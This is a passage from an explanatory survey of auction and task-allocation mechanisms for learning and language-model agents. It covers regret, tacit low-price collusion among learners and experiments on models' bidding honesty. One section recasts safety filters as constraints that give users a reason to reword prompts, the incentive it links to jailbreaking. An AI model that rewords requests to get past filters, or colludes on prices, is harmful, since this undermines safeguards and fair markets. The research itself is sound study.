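The allocator can avoid this problem by giving every agent a fixed number of trials, whatever it bids. It then has the same evidence at every possible bid and can calculate the payment. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008) prove in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* that there is essentially no alternative if the mechanism uses no randomness. In their model, each advertiser has a private value per click and bids once. The auctioneer then shows one advertisement per round without knowing how often users will click on each. With two advertisers, and under mild technical conditions, bids must not affect which advertisement is shown in any round whose result could influence later choices.

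This restriction makes learning slower. Suppose the allocator spends N rounds on trials. That costs an amount proportional to N, because many of the trials go to inferior agents. Its estimates are then off by about 1/√N, and if it picks the wrong agent as a result, it loses up to that much in each of the remaining rounds. The total loss is roughly

N + T/√N,

which is smallest when N is about T^(2/3), and the loss is then also of that order. An ordinary bandit algorithm, which ignores incentives, stops trying an agent as soon as it looks clearly worse, and loses only about √T. Over a million rounds, and leaving out constant factors, this means losing the value of 10,000 rounds instead of 1,000. The gap is even wider when one agent is clearly the best, because an ordinary algorithm's loss then grows only with the logarithm of T.

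Babaioff and colleagues prove that no mechanism with separate trial rounds can improve on the T^(2/3) rate. With more than two agents, their proof that truthful mechanisms must have such rounds also assumes that a change in one agent's bid never moves a round from a second agent to a third. Devanur and Kakade found the same rate in 2009 for the search engine's lost revenue, whereas Babaioff and colleagues measured the total value lost, as *Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions* (2010) explains.

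Randomness removes most of the penalty. *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010) describes mechanisms that occasionally replace an agent's bid with a random, less competitive one. The outcomes in those cases let the mechanisms estimate the payment that Myerson's formula requires without running the auction again. They lose no more than the best ordinary algorithms, up to constant factors, but payments vary with the random draws, and honesty is an agent's best strategy only on average over those draws.

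Other designs have a weaker honesty requirement. *Online Learning in Contextual Second-Price Pay-Per-Click Auctions* (2023) calls a fixed trial period impractical and requires only that honesty be the best strategy within each round. *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions* (2024) reduces the revenue loss to about √T over T rounds when advertisers care only about the current round. But an agent that plans ahead could bid below its cost in early rounds to build a record or keep a rival from being tried. AI agents that take thousands of similar jobs have the data and the motive to do this.

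### Agents that learn their own values

Sometimes the agents don't know their values either. Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, take the example of a cloud platform whose customers learn what a level of service is worth to them only by using it. In each round, the platform assigns service levels, charges prices and asks customers how well the service worked for them. Only the customer sees the result, so it can lie in every round, and it might accept early losses to get better terms later.

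Compared with a platform that knows all the values and runs VCG, a platform that has to learn them can lose total value, customers' profit or its own profit. At least one of these losses must be of order T^(2/3), even if every customer is honest. To set each customer's VCG price, the platform has to know how well the others would do without that customer, so it must keep testing assignments it would not otherwise use.

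Their algorithm, VCG-Learn, comes close to this limit by mixing trial rounds with rounds that use what it has learned. It isn't exactly truthful, but the total a customer can gain by lying is also of order T^(2/3), so the average gain per round shrinks over time. If a round is worth at most 1 to a customer and we again ignore constant factors, the average gain is about 0.1 after a thousand rounds and 0.01 after a million.

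Honest customers can also lose money, because the platform may overcharge them while its estimates are rough. If it learns only from the trial rounds, an honest customer's total loss could be of order T^(2/3). If it learns from every round, this possible loss falls to about √T, but the limit on what a customer can gain by lying then holds only if the other customers are honest.

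## Do bidders that learn by trial and error arrive at honest bids?

A truthful mechanism makes honest bidding the best strategy, but a bidding program still has to arrive at that strategy. A developer who understands the rules can instruct the program to report its true costs. Many developers instead use a general learning algorithm that tries different bids and favours those that earned the most, because the same code works under any rules. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos found in 2015 that advertisers' bids on Bing were consistent with this kind of learning. Most research on such learning concerns auctions like Bing's rather than the assignment of tasks.

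### How a no-regret learner picks a bid

Designers of neural-network auctions use "regret" for the misreport gain. For a learning bidder it means something else:

regret = (profit from the best single bid, repeated in every round) − (profit earned).

A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) expresses this as a test on a bidder's record. The bidder's average profit must be at least what each alternative bid would have earned on average against the same rival bids, minus a small allowance.

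Multiplicative weights is a classic algorithm of this kind. Suppose an allocator offers task 1 again and again in a second-price auction between A, whose cost is 2, and B, whose cost is 3. Bids are whole numbers up to a ceiling of 10, and neither program ever bids below its cost. B's program starts with equal weights on the bids from 3 to 10 and picks each bid with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it works out what every bid would have earned and multiplies that bid's weight by

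1 + η × profit,

where η is the learning rate. Suppose η is 0.1 and A bids 5. If B had bid 3 or 4, it would have won and earned 5 − 3 = 2, so the weights of those bids rise by 20%. A bid of 5 would have tied and earned 1 on average, so its weight rises by 10%. Higher bids would have lost, and their weights stay the same.

Multiplicative weights is a mean-based algorithm. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First-Price Auctions* (2021) describes mean-based algorithms as those that rarely pick actions whose average reward has been low so far.

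### The loser stops learning

Whenever B bids 3, only a bid of 2 guarantees that A wins, so that bid gains weight relative to all the others. A soon bids 2 in almost every round. B then earns nothing whatever it bids, so its weights stop changing. Its bids remain spread between 3 and 10, with somewhat more weight on the low ones because those won a few times at the start. A's average payment therefore settles above 3, and could be as high as 6.5, even though the mechanism is truthful.

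Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, proved that two multiplicative-weights learners with different, fixed values do not both arrive at honest bids in repeated second-price auctions. In their simulation, one bidder valued the item at 1 and the other at 0.5. The first bidder soon won every auction, as it should, but paid about 0.27 on average instead of the 0.5 that the other would have bid honestly.

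The proof starts with the low bidder, whose honest bid never does worse than its other bids and so keeps turning up in at least a fixed share of rounds. Each time the low bidder bids honestly, the high bidder's losing bids fall behind its winning ones. The chance that the high bidder makes a losing bid therefore shrinks geometrically, and it makes only a limited number of them, however long the auctions continue. The low bidder can learn only from the rounds with those losing bids, which are too few for it to single out its honest bid.

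This can happen even when honest bidding is dominant, because dominance only requires an honest bid to be at least as good as any other. Once the rival always wins, the honest bid is exactly as good as the others. The low price is also an equilibrium, since neither bidder can gain by changing only its own bid.

### Owners who mislead their own learners

These low prices give owners a reason to lie to their own programs. Suppose an owner values the item at 0.4 and faces a rival program with a value of 0.5. If the owner enters the true value, 0.4, the program almost always loses. If the owner enters 1, the program almost always wins, the rival's bids settle at about 0.27 on average, and the owner makes about 0.13 per auction. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated 50,000 auctions for each value the owner could enter and found that the profit kept rising as the owner exaggerated more. A program with a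 higher declared value makes fewer low bids at the start, so its rival has fewer chances to learn.

The same lie can work in the running example. If B's owner enters a cost of 0, B's program can take task 1 from A. A's bids then settle between 2 and 10, and B's owner profits if those bids average more than 3. B would do the work at a cost of 3 instead of A doing it at 2, so the misreport could waste resources as well as raise the price.

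The lie is risky if both owners try it. In the sale, extreme exaggeration is an owner's best reply only while the rival's declared value stays below a limit somewhat less than twice the owner's true value. Above that limit, the winner pays more than the item is worth to it. The losing owner gets nothing from any entry that leaves its program the loser, so it has no particular reason to enter the truth. Kolumbus and Nisan therefore found many possible equilibria between the owners and no natural way to predict which one they would reach.

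### First-price auctions reverse the result

In a first-price auction, the winner has a reason to lower its bid. If it bids below the other bidder's value, the other bidder sometimes wins, makes a profit and learns to bid higher. Both bids end up near the lower of the two values. In the simulation with values of 1 and 0.5, the price converged to 0.5, the price honest bidders would have paid in a second-price auction.

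The programs don't bid honestly, since the winner bids about half its value. But their owners face the same outcomes as in a second-price auction with honest bids, so in the long run an owner gains nothing by giving its program a false value. Kolumbus and Nisan proved this for any two mean-based no-regret learners whose bids settle into a stable long-run pattern. Based on simulations, they conjectured that the result holds for multiplicative-weights learners without assuming a stable pattern.

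Low regret alone doesn't ensure competitive bids. Suppose two bidders each value an item at 1, and the winner pays its own bid. In every round they make the same bid, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with equal frequency. Each wins half the time and earns about 0.271 per round. A bidder that always bid just over 0.46 would win half the rounds and earn 0.54 each time, or 0.27 on average, and no other fixed bid does better. Neither bidder has any regret, yet the average price is only 0.46 when competition should push it close to 1. Some no-regret algorithms reach this pattern, but mean-based ones can't settle into it.

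The reversal also fails when there is more than one item. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price auction for two advertising positions, one of which brought twice as many clicks as the other. Two advertisers valued each click at 1. Their bidding programs raised their bids together to about half the value of a click. One program then dropped its bid to zero, because the lower position was now more profitable, and the bids began to rise again. The auctioneer received 31% of the total value when both advertisers entered their true values. But the advertisers could do better if one entered an extremely high value and the other entered about 0.54, which reduced the auctioneer's share to 11%.

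### When values change every round

Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*, proving that mean-based learners bid honestly with high probability in second-price auctions and in VCG auctions for several advertising positions. In first-price auctions with two bidders and uniformly distributed values, the learners bid about half their value, the same strategy as Alice and Bob.

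Their bidders draw new values in every round, so nobody loses all the time. For task 1, suppose B's cost is 3 this round and it bids 5. If A's cost is 4 and A bids honestly, B loses a task that would have earned it 1. Such rounds keep occurring, and in each one B would have done better by bidding honestly. The hardest step in the proof is to show that honest bidding keeps this advantage while all the bidders are still learning.

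The theorem also assumes that every bidder starts with a long phase of random bids. With two bidders and ten equally likely values, the published formula guarantees 95% honesty only after about 5.6 million random rounds, even if the algorithm makes no mistakes after that. Bidders learned much faster in the simulations by Feng and colleagues, so the formula probably greatly overstates how many rounds are needed.

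But changing values slow learning, because the program has to learn a separate bid for each value. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023), which compares several learning algorithms this way, runs each of these experiments for ten million rounds because each value gets so little feedback. Deep reinforcement learning can reduce the problem by using a neural network that applies what it learns about one value to similar ones. Feng and colleagues tried this with deep Q-learning and 100 possible bids, and the programs again learned to bid honestly in second-price auctions. The PPO bidders in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* learned only first-price bids, so they provide no evidence on this point.

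### Learning rates and random offers

In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) attribute the disagreement to whether the ranking of the bidders changes between rounds. If the same bidder would win every round, the runner-up lacks the information it needs to learn to bid honestly. They extend the negative result from second-price auctions to nearly all truthful auctions without randomness, but find an exception when the two programs learn at different speeds.

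In the running example, A needs roughly 1/η_A rounds to give up its losing bids, where η_A is its learning rate. During that time, B's honest bid builds up a profit lead over its other bids proportional to 1/η_A. B's program converts this lead into weights at its own learning rate, η_B, so the honest bid's advantage in weight grows exponentially with η_B/η_A. If the rates are similar, that advantage remains modest. If B learns far faster than A in second-price auctions, its honest bid takes nearly all the weight, though strictly this requires η_B/η_A to grow without limit as the number of rounds increases. Owners can't count on this, since neither knows in advance which of them will be the runner-up. If they choose their learning rates before drawing values from the same distribution, the runner-up fails to become honest at least half the time.

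An allocator can solve the problem by adding randomness. Suppose in 2% of rounds it picks A or B at random and offers task 1 at a price drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. The chosen agent gets the task if its bid is no higher than the price. If B bids 5 instead of 3, it misses every offer between 3 and 5, which costs it 0.2 on average each time the allocator picks it. The loss averages 0.002 per round, or about 20 over 10,000 rounds, and B's program can learn from it even if A wins every ordinary auction.

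Aggarwal and colleagues call an auction strictly truthful if an honest bid is always better than any other. They proved that mean-based learners become honest in any such auction, and also in an ordinary truthful auction with even a little of a strictly truthful one mixed in. An owner's gain from misleading its own program then shrinks towards zero. But the mixed auction's random offers sometimes give the work to the more expensive agent, or to nobody.

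Aggarwal and colleagues also calculated how much revenue a seller loses compared with honest bidding in a second-price auction. If the seller uses the same truthful auction for all T rounds, in the worst case the loss grows at least as fast as about T^(3/4). If the seller starts with a strictly truthful auction and later switches to a second-price one, the loss is about √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the seller would lose the revenue of about 32,000 rounds in the first case and 1,000 in the second. The seller has to decide in advance when to switch, because otherwise bidders could influence the timing.

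### Q-learners and low first-price bids

Q-learning is a basic method of reinforcement learning. The program keeps an estimate Q(b) of how much it will earn, now and later, if it bids b. After making that bid and earning r, it changes the estimate to

(1 − α) × Q(b) + α × (r + γ × the highest Q),

where α sets how quickly new results replace old ones and γ sets how much future profits count. The program usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. In this version, it updates only the bid it made, so its other estimates can be badly out of date.

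In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learners bid between 0.05 and 0.95, in steps of 0.05, for an item that both valued at 1. In a single auction, the only equilibrium under either payment rule is for both to bid 0.95. Over 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each, the learners converged to 0.95 in second-price auctions, but their average bid in first-price auctions was 0.24.

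To see how first-price bids stay low, suppose both programs bid 0.3 and one tries 0.4. It wins every round, so it continues to bid 0.4. The other program keeps losing and experiments until it bids 0.4 too. They then share the wins as before but pay more. Each program's old estimate of its payoff from bidding 0.3 is now higher than its current estimate for 0.4, so both drift back down. In a second-price auction the winner saves nothing by lowering its bid, so bids tend to rise until they reach the top of the range.

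Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations, including that second-price bidders never discover low bids. They started bids at 0.4 in both first-price and second-price auctions. With enough experimentation, the second-price bids rose to the highest level, while the first-price bids stayed low.

They addressed this by telling each bidder the lowest bid that would have won, which lets the program update its estimates for every bid at once. If the rival has just bid 0.4, a bid of 0.3 would have earned nothing, so the program lowers its outdated estimate for 0.3. With this change, first-price bids came close to 0.95. Google began giving bidders this information when it moved its display advertising auctions to first-price rules in 2019.

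The second-price result is weaker evidence for honesty than it appears, because the two bidders have the same value. This means that neither always comes second, and a losing bidder can always earn something by bidding higher.

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, studied which learners avoid similar behaviour when two sellers set prices. In earlier simulations, Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learners typically captured about 70% of the extra profit available from a monopoly price. Nisan and Zerah proved that prices stay competitive if both learners drop any action that did worse than some alternative in almost every past round. Multiplicative weights meets this condition, but Q-learning doesn't, because a Q-learner may forgo a price cut that would raise its profit now if it expects the cut to lower its profits later. The condition would not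 help B in the repeated second-price auction, though, because B's inflated bids do exactly as well as its honest bid in almost every round.

The results for auctions compare as follows.

| Study | Learners | Values | Second-price bids | First-price bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Mean-based, after a random phase | Redrawn each round | Honest | About half of value (two bidders, uniform values) |
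| Kolumbus and Nisan | Multiplicative weights | Fixed and different | Runner-up bids below its value | Both near the lower value |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Multiplicative weights, various learning rates | Fixed and different | Runner-up honest only if it learns much faster | Not studied |
| Banchio and Skrzypacz | Q-learning | Fixed and equal | Highest bid allowed | About a quarter of value |

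### Results that change with the algorithm

Even these findings may depend on details of the learning algorithm. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) varied ten features of auctions between Q-learners at once, including the payment rule, the number of bidders, the learning rate and the method of exploration. It ran each of 512 combinations twice, with 100,000 auctions per run. All bidders valued the item at 1, so honest bidding in a second-price auction would have produced revenue of 1. Revenue averaged 0.813 in second-price auctions and 0.819 in first-price ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Q-learners in second-price auctions therefore often bid below their true value.

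Increasing the number of bidders from two to four had a much larger effect, raising revenue by 21%. It also changed which auction rule earned more. Rawat's estimates imply that first-price auctions brought in about 0.06 more than second-price auctions with two bidders, but about 0.05 less with four. Rawat's experiments also give reason to doubt the remedy of updating every estimate at once. Learners that did so generated about 0.07 less revenue on average than learners that updated only the estimate for the bid they had made.

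The results changed again with other kinds of bidding program. Second-price auctions earned more when bidders used contextual bandits, which predict the profit of each bid from information such as the bidder's current value, while first-price auctions earned more with budget-pacing programs. These programs lower their bids when they are spending too fast. Rawat points out that large advertising platforms mostly use pacing, so advice based on Q-learning may be wrong for them.

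These experiments measure revenue, which is an imperfect measure of honesty. A pacing program can benefit from bidding below its value even in a second-price auction, because money it spends now is not available for a better opportunity later.

### From selling items to assigning tasks

When agents bid to do work, the directions reverse, so a runner-up that never learns to be honest asks for too much and the allocator overpays the winner. When there are several tasks, one runner-up's inflated report can raise the VCG payments to several winners. In the running example, C gets no task if everyone is honest, so it has little to learn from. Suppose its report for task 2 drifts from 7 to 9. The assignment stays the same and C still earns nothing, but A's payment rises from 7 to 9 and B's from 4 to 6, so the allocator pays 15 instead of 11.

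How likely this is depends on the work. Kolumbus and Nisan's result applies to an agent that does the same routine job every day at stable costs. If tasks vary enough that different agents are cheapest on different days, the result by Feng and colleagues is a better guide. But their VCG theorem doesn't fully cover the running example, because it assumes each bidder has a single private value that applies to every position, while A, B and C each have a separate cost for each task.

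Separate costs also make learning harder. With eleven possible bids per task, an agent has 121 possible reports for two tasks and about 26 billion for ten, far too many to try one by one. The simplest forms of these algorithms also assume that a bidder can work out what each of its other possible bids would have earned. An agent that is told only that it lost can't do this, so an allocator that wants agents to learn honest bids would have to tell them more.

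Budget pacing has a counterpart in task markets. An agent with limited capacity may ask for more than its immediate cost, as A did when the allocator auctioned task 1 before task 2. An allocator that sees only the bids could easily mistake such a high bid for a failure to learn or for collusion.

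## When does an agent's owner gain by misleading it?

An owner that delegates bidding gives its agent an instruction, such as what each task costs, and the agent then sends a report to the allocator. Either can be false. A truthful mechanism removes the reason to falsify the report, but the owner may still have a reason to falsify the instruction. Kolumbus and Nisan found such a case, in which owners exaggerated their values to their own learning programs.

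An owner can gain by misleading its agent even if the agent doesn't learn. Suppose A's software adds a safety margin of 40% to every cost its owner enters, and the allocator uses VCG payments. If the owner enters the true costs, 2 and 5, A reports 2.8 and 7. The allocator then gives task 1 to A and task 2 to C, because this appears to cost 9.8, while the efficient assignment appears to cost 10. A receives 3 for a task that costs 2, a profit of 1. If the owner instead enters about 1.43 and 3.57, A reports the true costs, gets task 2 for a payment of 7, and makes a profit of 2.

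### The gain equals a gap in the agent's behaviour

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, treats an agent as a fixed rule that turns each possible instruction into an action, such as a bid. Some actions are out of reach because no instruction produces them. The paper's central identity is

most the owner can gain by a false instruction = (profit from the best action within reach) − (profit from the action that follows an honest instruction).

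Choosing an instruction amounts to choosing a reachable action, so the best instruction yields the same profit as the best reachable action. Subtracting the honest instruction's profit from both sides proves the identity.

For A's owner, the gap is 2 − 1 = 1. In general, both profits are averages over what the other agents might do, assuming their owners instruct them honestly. Dube calls the gap "within-range regret", and calls an agent loyal if it always picks the best action for its owner among those it can produce. If an agent is loyal, honest instructions are optimal for its owner under any payment rule.

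The identity nearly restates its own definitions. Dube presents it as a generalisation of Kolumbus and Nisan's finding. It is useful because it distinguishes an agent that performs badly from one that rewards lying. An agent that reports costs of 4 and 4 whatever its owner enters may lose a lot of money, but the owner can't gain by lying to it. In 58% of 60,000 randomly generated games, the best reachable action was worse than the best possible action. In 20% of the games, an honest instruction produced the best reachable action.

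Whether owners should be honest depends on how the agent bids as well as on the payment rule. If the agent passes on the value its owner enters, the owner should enter the true value in a second-price auction and a lower one in a first-price auction. With Kolumbus and Nisan's learning programs, owners had reason to be honest in the first-price auction but not in the second-price one.

### Constraints on the agent

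A limit on what an agent may do can create the same gap. Dube's example is a rule that caps bids at 40% of the value the owner enters, when the best bid is half the true value. In the first-price auction between Alice and Bob, suppose Alice's value is 0.8, so her best bid is 0.4. If she enters 0.8, her agent can bid at most 0.32. If she overstates her value by 25% and enters 1, the cap rises to 0.4. Her agent then bids 0.4, and her average profit rises from 0.307 to 0.32.

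From such cases Dube derives a trilemma. If the owner has a single best action, no constraint on the agent can do all of the following at once:

- bind, meaning that an honest instruction no longer leads to the owner's best action;
- keep honest instructions optimal;
- leave the best action reachable through some instruction.

If the best action is still reachable, an honest instruction can be optimal only if it leads to that action, which means the constraint doesn't bind. The 40% cap binds but leaves Alice's best bid reachable, so she gains by lying. A fixed ceiling of 0.3 would keep her honest, because no instruction could produce a higher bid, but it would limit her profit to at most 0.30.

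The paper uses "binding" in an unusual sense, because a rule that changes nothing still counts as binding if the agent was already bidding badly. Under that definition, the trilemma amounts to little more than the identity: if an honest instruction doesn't lead to the best action and another instruction does, the other instruction is better. The paper also divides the owner's loss into a part that a false instruction can recover and a part that no instruction can. Alice can recover her whole loss of about 0.013 under the 40% cap, but none of her loss of 0.02 under the fixed ceiling.

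A cap can put one owner's best action out of reach while leaving another's available. Alice could enter 1 because her agent accepts values up to 1, but an owner whose value really is 1 wants to bid 0.5 and can't bid above 0.4. Dube shows that if the list of possible actions is finite and the agent was loyal to every owner before the cap, any cap that binds for anyone puts some owner's best action out of reach.

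Designers can avoid rewarding lies by applying the constraint before the agent chooses its bid. The 40% cap changes the bid afterwards. If the agent instead knows which bids are allowed and picks the best of them for its owner, the owner again does best by giving honest instructions, though it may do worse than it would without the constraint. Dube applies this to language models. If a filter changes a model's chosen output while a better one is still available, users have a reason to reword their prompts, which the paper describes as the incentive behind jailbreaking.

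If every owner can still reach its best action under a second-price or VCG rule, the assignment and payments can be the same as without the constraint, and only the instructions change. This need not hold in other games. Suppose two agents earn 4 each if both cooperate, an agent that cooperates alone earns nothing, and an agent that plays safe always earns 3. Playing safe is best against an opponent equally likely to do either. A rule against cooperating therefore preserves each agent's best action by the paper's definition, but the agents then earn 6 together instead of the 8 they could earn by cooperating.

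### An artificial cap on 25 language models

In July 2026, Dube tested these predictions on 25 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model bid for a client in a first-price auction against one rival, whose bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. Dube gave the model the client's value and instructed it to maximise the client's expected surplus. Dube did not tell the model that a program would then reduce its bid, counting only 40% of any amount above 40.

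A client with a value of 200 does best with a bid of 100, which gives an average profit of 33.3. If the client truthfully states 200, a typical model bids 100, but the program reduces this to 64, and the average profit is (200 − 64) × 64/300 = 29.0. If the client overstates its value as 375, the model bids 188, the program reduces this to 99, and the client recovers almost all of the lost profit.

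The experiment tested each model with 25 stated values from 50 to 650 and compared the results for five true values. On average, clients of every model could gain by overstating their value. Seventeen models always bid half the stated value, up to the limit of 300, so their results were identical. Their clients could gain 5.79 on average, and the most profitable stated value averaged 1.76 times the true one. The smallest gain was 2.24, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which bid less precisely. When the program applied a hard ceiling of 40 to the same bids, no client could gain by lying, but the ceiling left them 16.2 worse off on average.

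Because of the cap, the agents' clients also gained by lying in a second-price auction, where they would otherwise do best to be honest. Dube tested one model from each provider in this auction and found that the best value for a client to state averaged 1.54 times the true value.

These numbers are weak evidence about real safety measures. Once a model bids half the stated value, the figure of 5.79 follows from the cap's formula, so the seventeen identical results repeat one calculation. The experiment shows that capable models can work out the best bid in a simple auction, and that an owner can then gain by giving a false instruction if the model doesn't know about the cap. Dube says that the cap was imposed from outside and did not come from any model's safety training, and lists measuring the gap from models' own refusals as an open problem.

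A refusal also differs from a cap on bids because it may depend on the wording of a request in ways that nobody can list. Even if a profitable rewording exists, the identity therefore doesn't show how hard it is to find. And when a request is harmful, the designer usually wants to make the user's preferred outcome unattainable. The trilemma allows this, since a constraint can bind and still keep honest instructions optimal if it gives up the third property.

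In two further tests, the same five models could take the constraint into account. In the first, each model chose from a menu of bids at a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the stated value. Four models chose half, so their clients had no reason to lie. GPT-4o chose three quarters, so its client would have profited by understating the value. But the menu included the best bid, so unlike the cap, it did not reduce a competent bidder's profit.

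In the second test, the models received the cap's formula. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 corrected for it almost perfectly. The other three overcorrected, and their clients could then gain between 9.0 and 14.1 by misstating their value, more than when the models had no information about the cap. An owner who discloses a constraint to an agent therefore depends on the agent to calculate the correction accurately.

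An owner or platform could estimate the gap for its own agent by trying many instructions. Calculating it exactly is intractable when there are too many possible instructions to list, as there are for a language model. A sample of instructions can miss the most profitable lie, which is why RegretFormer looked almost truthful. The estimate also applies to only one version of the model, so it goes out of date if the provider updates the model without notice. Dube proposes repeating the measurement once the agent's behaviour has drifted by a set amount.

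### Advertisers and their automated bidders

Many advertisers already instruct programs to bid for them. An advertiser enters a goal and a limit, such as a total budget or a target cost per sale, and the program bids on each search. *Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding* (2020) pointed out early on that advertisers have no incentive to state their true demands unless doing so serves their own goals.

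*Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) defines an auction as auto-bidding incentive compatible if an advertiser can't gain by misstating its limit to its bidder. The paper assumes that advertisers want as much value as possible within the limit, rather than the largest profit. Its introductory example has two advertisers and four searches, each sold in a second-price auction.

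| | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Search 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

The true budgets are 20 and 49. Each automated bidder sets its bids by multiplying all its advertiser's values by one factor. If both advertisers are honest, the bidders can settle on factors of 0.7 and 0.91. Advertiser 1 then wins searches 1 and 2, worth 42.1 to it, and pays 19.1.

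Now suppose advertiser 1 enters a budget of 10. The bidders can settle on factors of 1 and about 0.22. Advertiser 1 then wins the first three searches, worth 72.1, and pays 10 in total. Its rival can't take back search 3, because searches 3 and 4 together would cost it 50, one more than its budget.

Honesty can also lead to the better outcome, but lying rules out the worse one. For advertiser 1 to keep just searches 1 and 2 with only 10 to spend, both bidders' factors would have to be low, but its rival could then afford search 2 as well. Whether lying is worthwhile therefore depends on which outcome the advertiser expects from honesty. For this reason, *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Liaw and Zhu, 2025) defines honesty separately for cautious and optimistic advertisers.

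Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that neither first-price nor second-price auctions are incentive compatible in this sense, whether the limit is a budget or a target cost. Nor is any truthful auction that treats bidders equally and gives the same result when all bids are multiplied by the same number. They find that first-price auctions are an exception if each bidder must use a single factor for all its bids. Advertisers might still gain by splitting a campaign in two, since using a single factor isn't the best way to bid in a first-price auction.

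With two advertisers, lying also stops being useful when they value the searches very similarly and so compete hard for all of them. An owner who gives an agent a fixed budget to buy as much work as possible from other agents is in much the same position. The owner has more reason to misstate the budget when rival buyers want different kinds of work.

Dube counts these results as instances of the identity, but that is doubtful because the identity holds the other agents' actions fixed. The lie succeeds because the rival's bidder reacts to it. If the rival's factor had stayed at 0.91, a reported budget of 10 would have won advertiser 1 only search 1, worth 2.1. The identity would hold if the whole contest between the bidders were treated as part of the mechanism, but the gap would then no longer measure loyalty, since advertiser 1's bidder does the best it can for its advertiser throughout.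 An owner can therefore gain by misleading even a perfectly loyal agent if the lie changes how other agents behave, as also happened between the learning programs in Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price auctions.

### Do prompts break VCG?

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that VCG itself fails for language-model agents because the same model values the same outcome differently under different prompts. Guo's example is a compliance assistant shared by an institution that wants lenient readings of the rules, regulators that want strict ones and auditors that want reproducible ones. According to the thesis's theorem, an agent whose preferences reverse with the prompt can do strictly better by misreporting than by reporting truthfully.

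The conclusion depends on whose valuation counts as the true one. Suppose A's model estimates A's costs at 2 and 5 under one prompt, and at 2 and 6.5 under another. The allocator uses VCG, and B and C are honest.

| A's report | Result for A | Profit if the costs are 2 and 5 | Profit if the costs are 2 and 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | Task 2, paid 7 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 6.5 | Task 1, paid 3 | 1 | 1 |

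In each profit column, the report that matches the costs is the most profitable. A false report looks profitable only if A reports under one prompt and its profit is measured under the other. The VCG proof holds for any fixed costs, wherever they come from, so VCG remains truthful relative to any one fixed valuation. Guo's theorem applies only when there is no single fixed valuation. The thesis places the result among those on "endogenous types", meaning private information that can change.

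For an agent that works for pay, it is natural to treat the costs its owner actually bears as its true costs. A prompt that leads the agent to report other costs is then a poor instruction. The owner can gain by rewording it, as A's owner did by entering lower costs, even though the allocator's rule is still truthful. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) similarly distinguishes the rule from the agents' behavior. Honesty is provably optimal in a single-item VCG auction, but how truthfully agents behaved in the paper's tests varied by model.

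The proof treats an agent's costs as given, so it would no longer apply if the agent's report could change them. Suppose A's report stays in its context while it works, and having claimed that task 2 is difficult leads A to spend more tokens on it. An allocator could reduce this risk by running the bidding and the work in separate contexts.

As a remedy, Guo recommends "obviously strategy-proof" mechanisms, in which an agent can recognise that honesty is best without reasoning through everything the others might do. The thesis estimates that four older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, would still fall short of full honesty by 0.127 to 0.220. Simpler rules may well help an agent that reasons badly about auctions, but they can't determine which of two conflicting valuations it should report.

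### Owners who say too little

An owner may leave an agent badly informed without meaning to mislead it. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. Agents running on Claude then traded the books on their behalf. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

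Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It also found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. A truthful payment rule can't supply that information, so even a VCG allocator would have given the books to the people whose agents thought they wanted them most.

Dube advises owners to tell an agent only what it needs to reach their best outcome, because an agent that secretly serves somebody else could exploit any further information. Most agents in Project Swap probably knew too little about their owners to reach that outcome.

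## Do language models bid their true values?

A language model that bids from a prompt has no earlier rounds to learn from. Researchers can test its honesty more easily than a real allocator can, because they choose the item's value. If they tell the model that an item is worth 34 and it bids 30, the low bid can't be due to a careless owner or a poor estimate.

Kehang Zhu, Anand Shah and David Parkes ran thousands of such auctions for *Engineering Simplicity*. The main ones were second-price auctions between three bidders with values from 0 to 49. The models wrote a short plan before each bid. The researchers deliberately chose four older models that could follow the rules but still made mistakes. The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's value.

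| Model | Sealed bid | Rising clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models bid below their true values on average in the sealed auctions. Gemma's average shortfall was about a fifth of the average value, and some bids missed by 10 to 20. Claude's average bid was close to its true value partly because its high and low bids cancelled out. Its average error, ignoring direction, was about 2.

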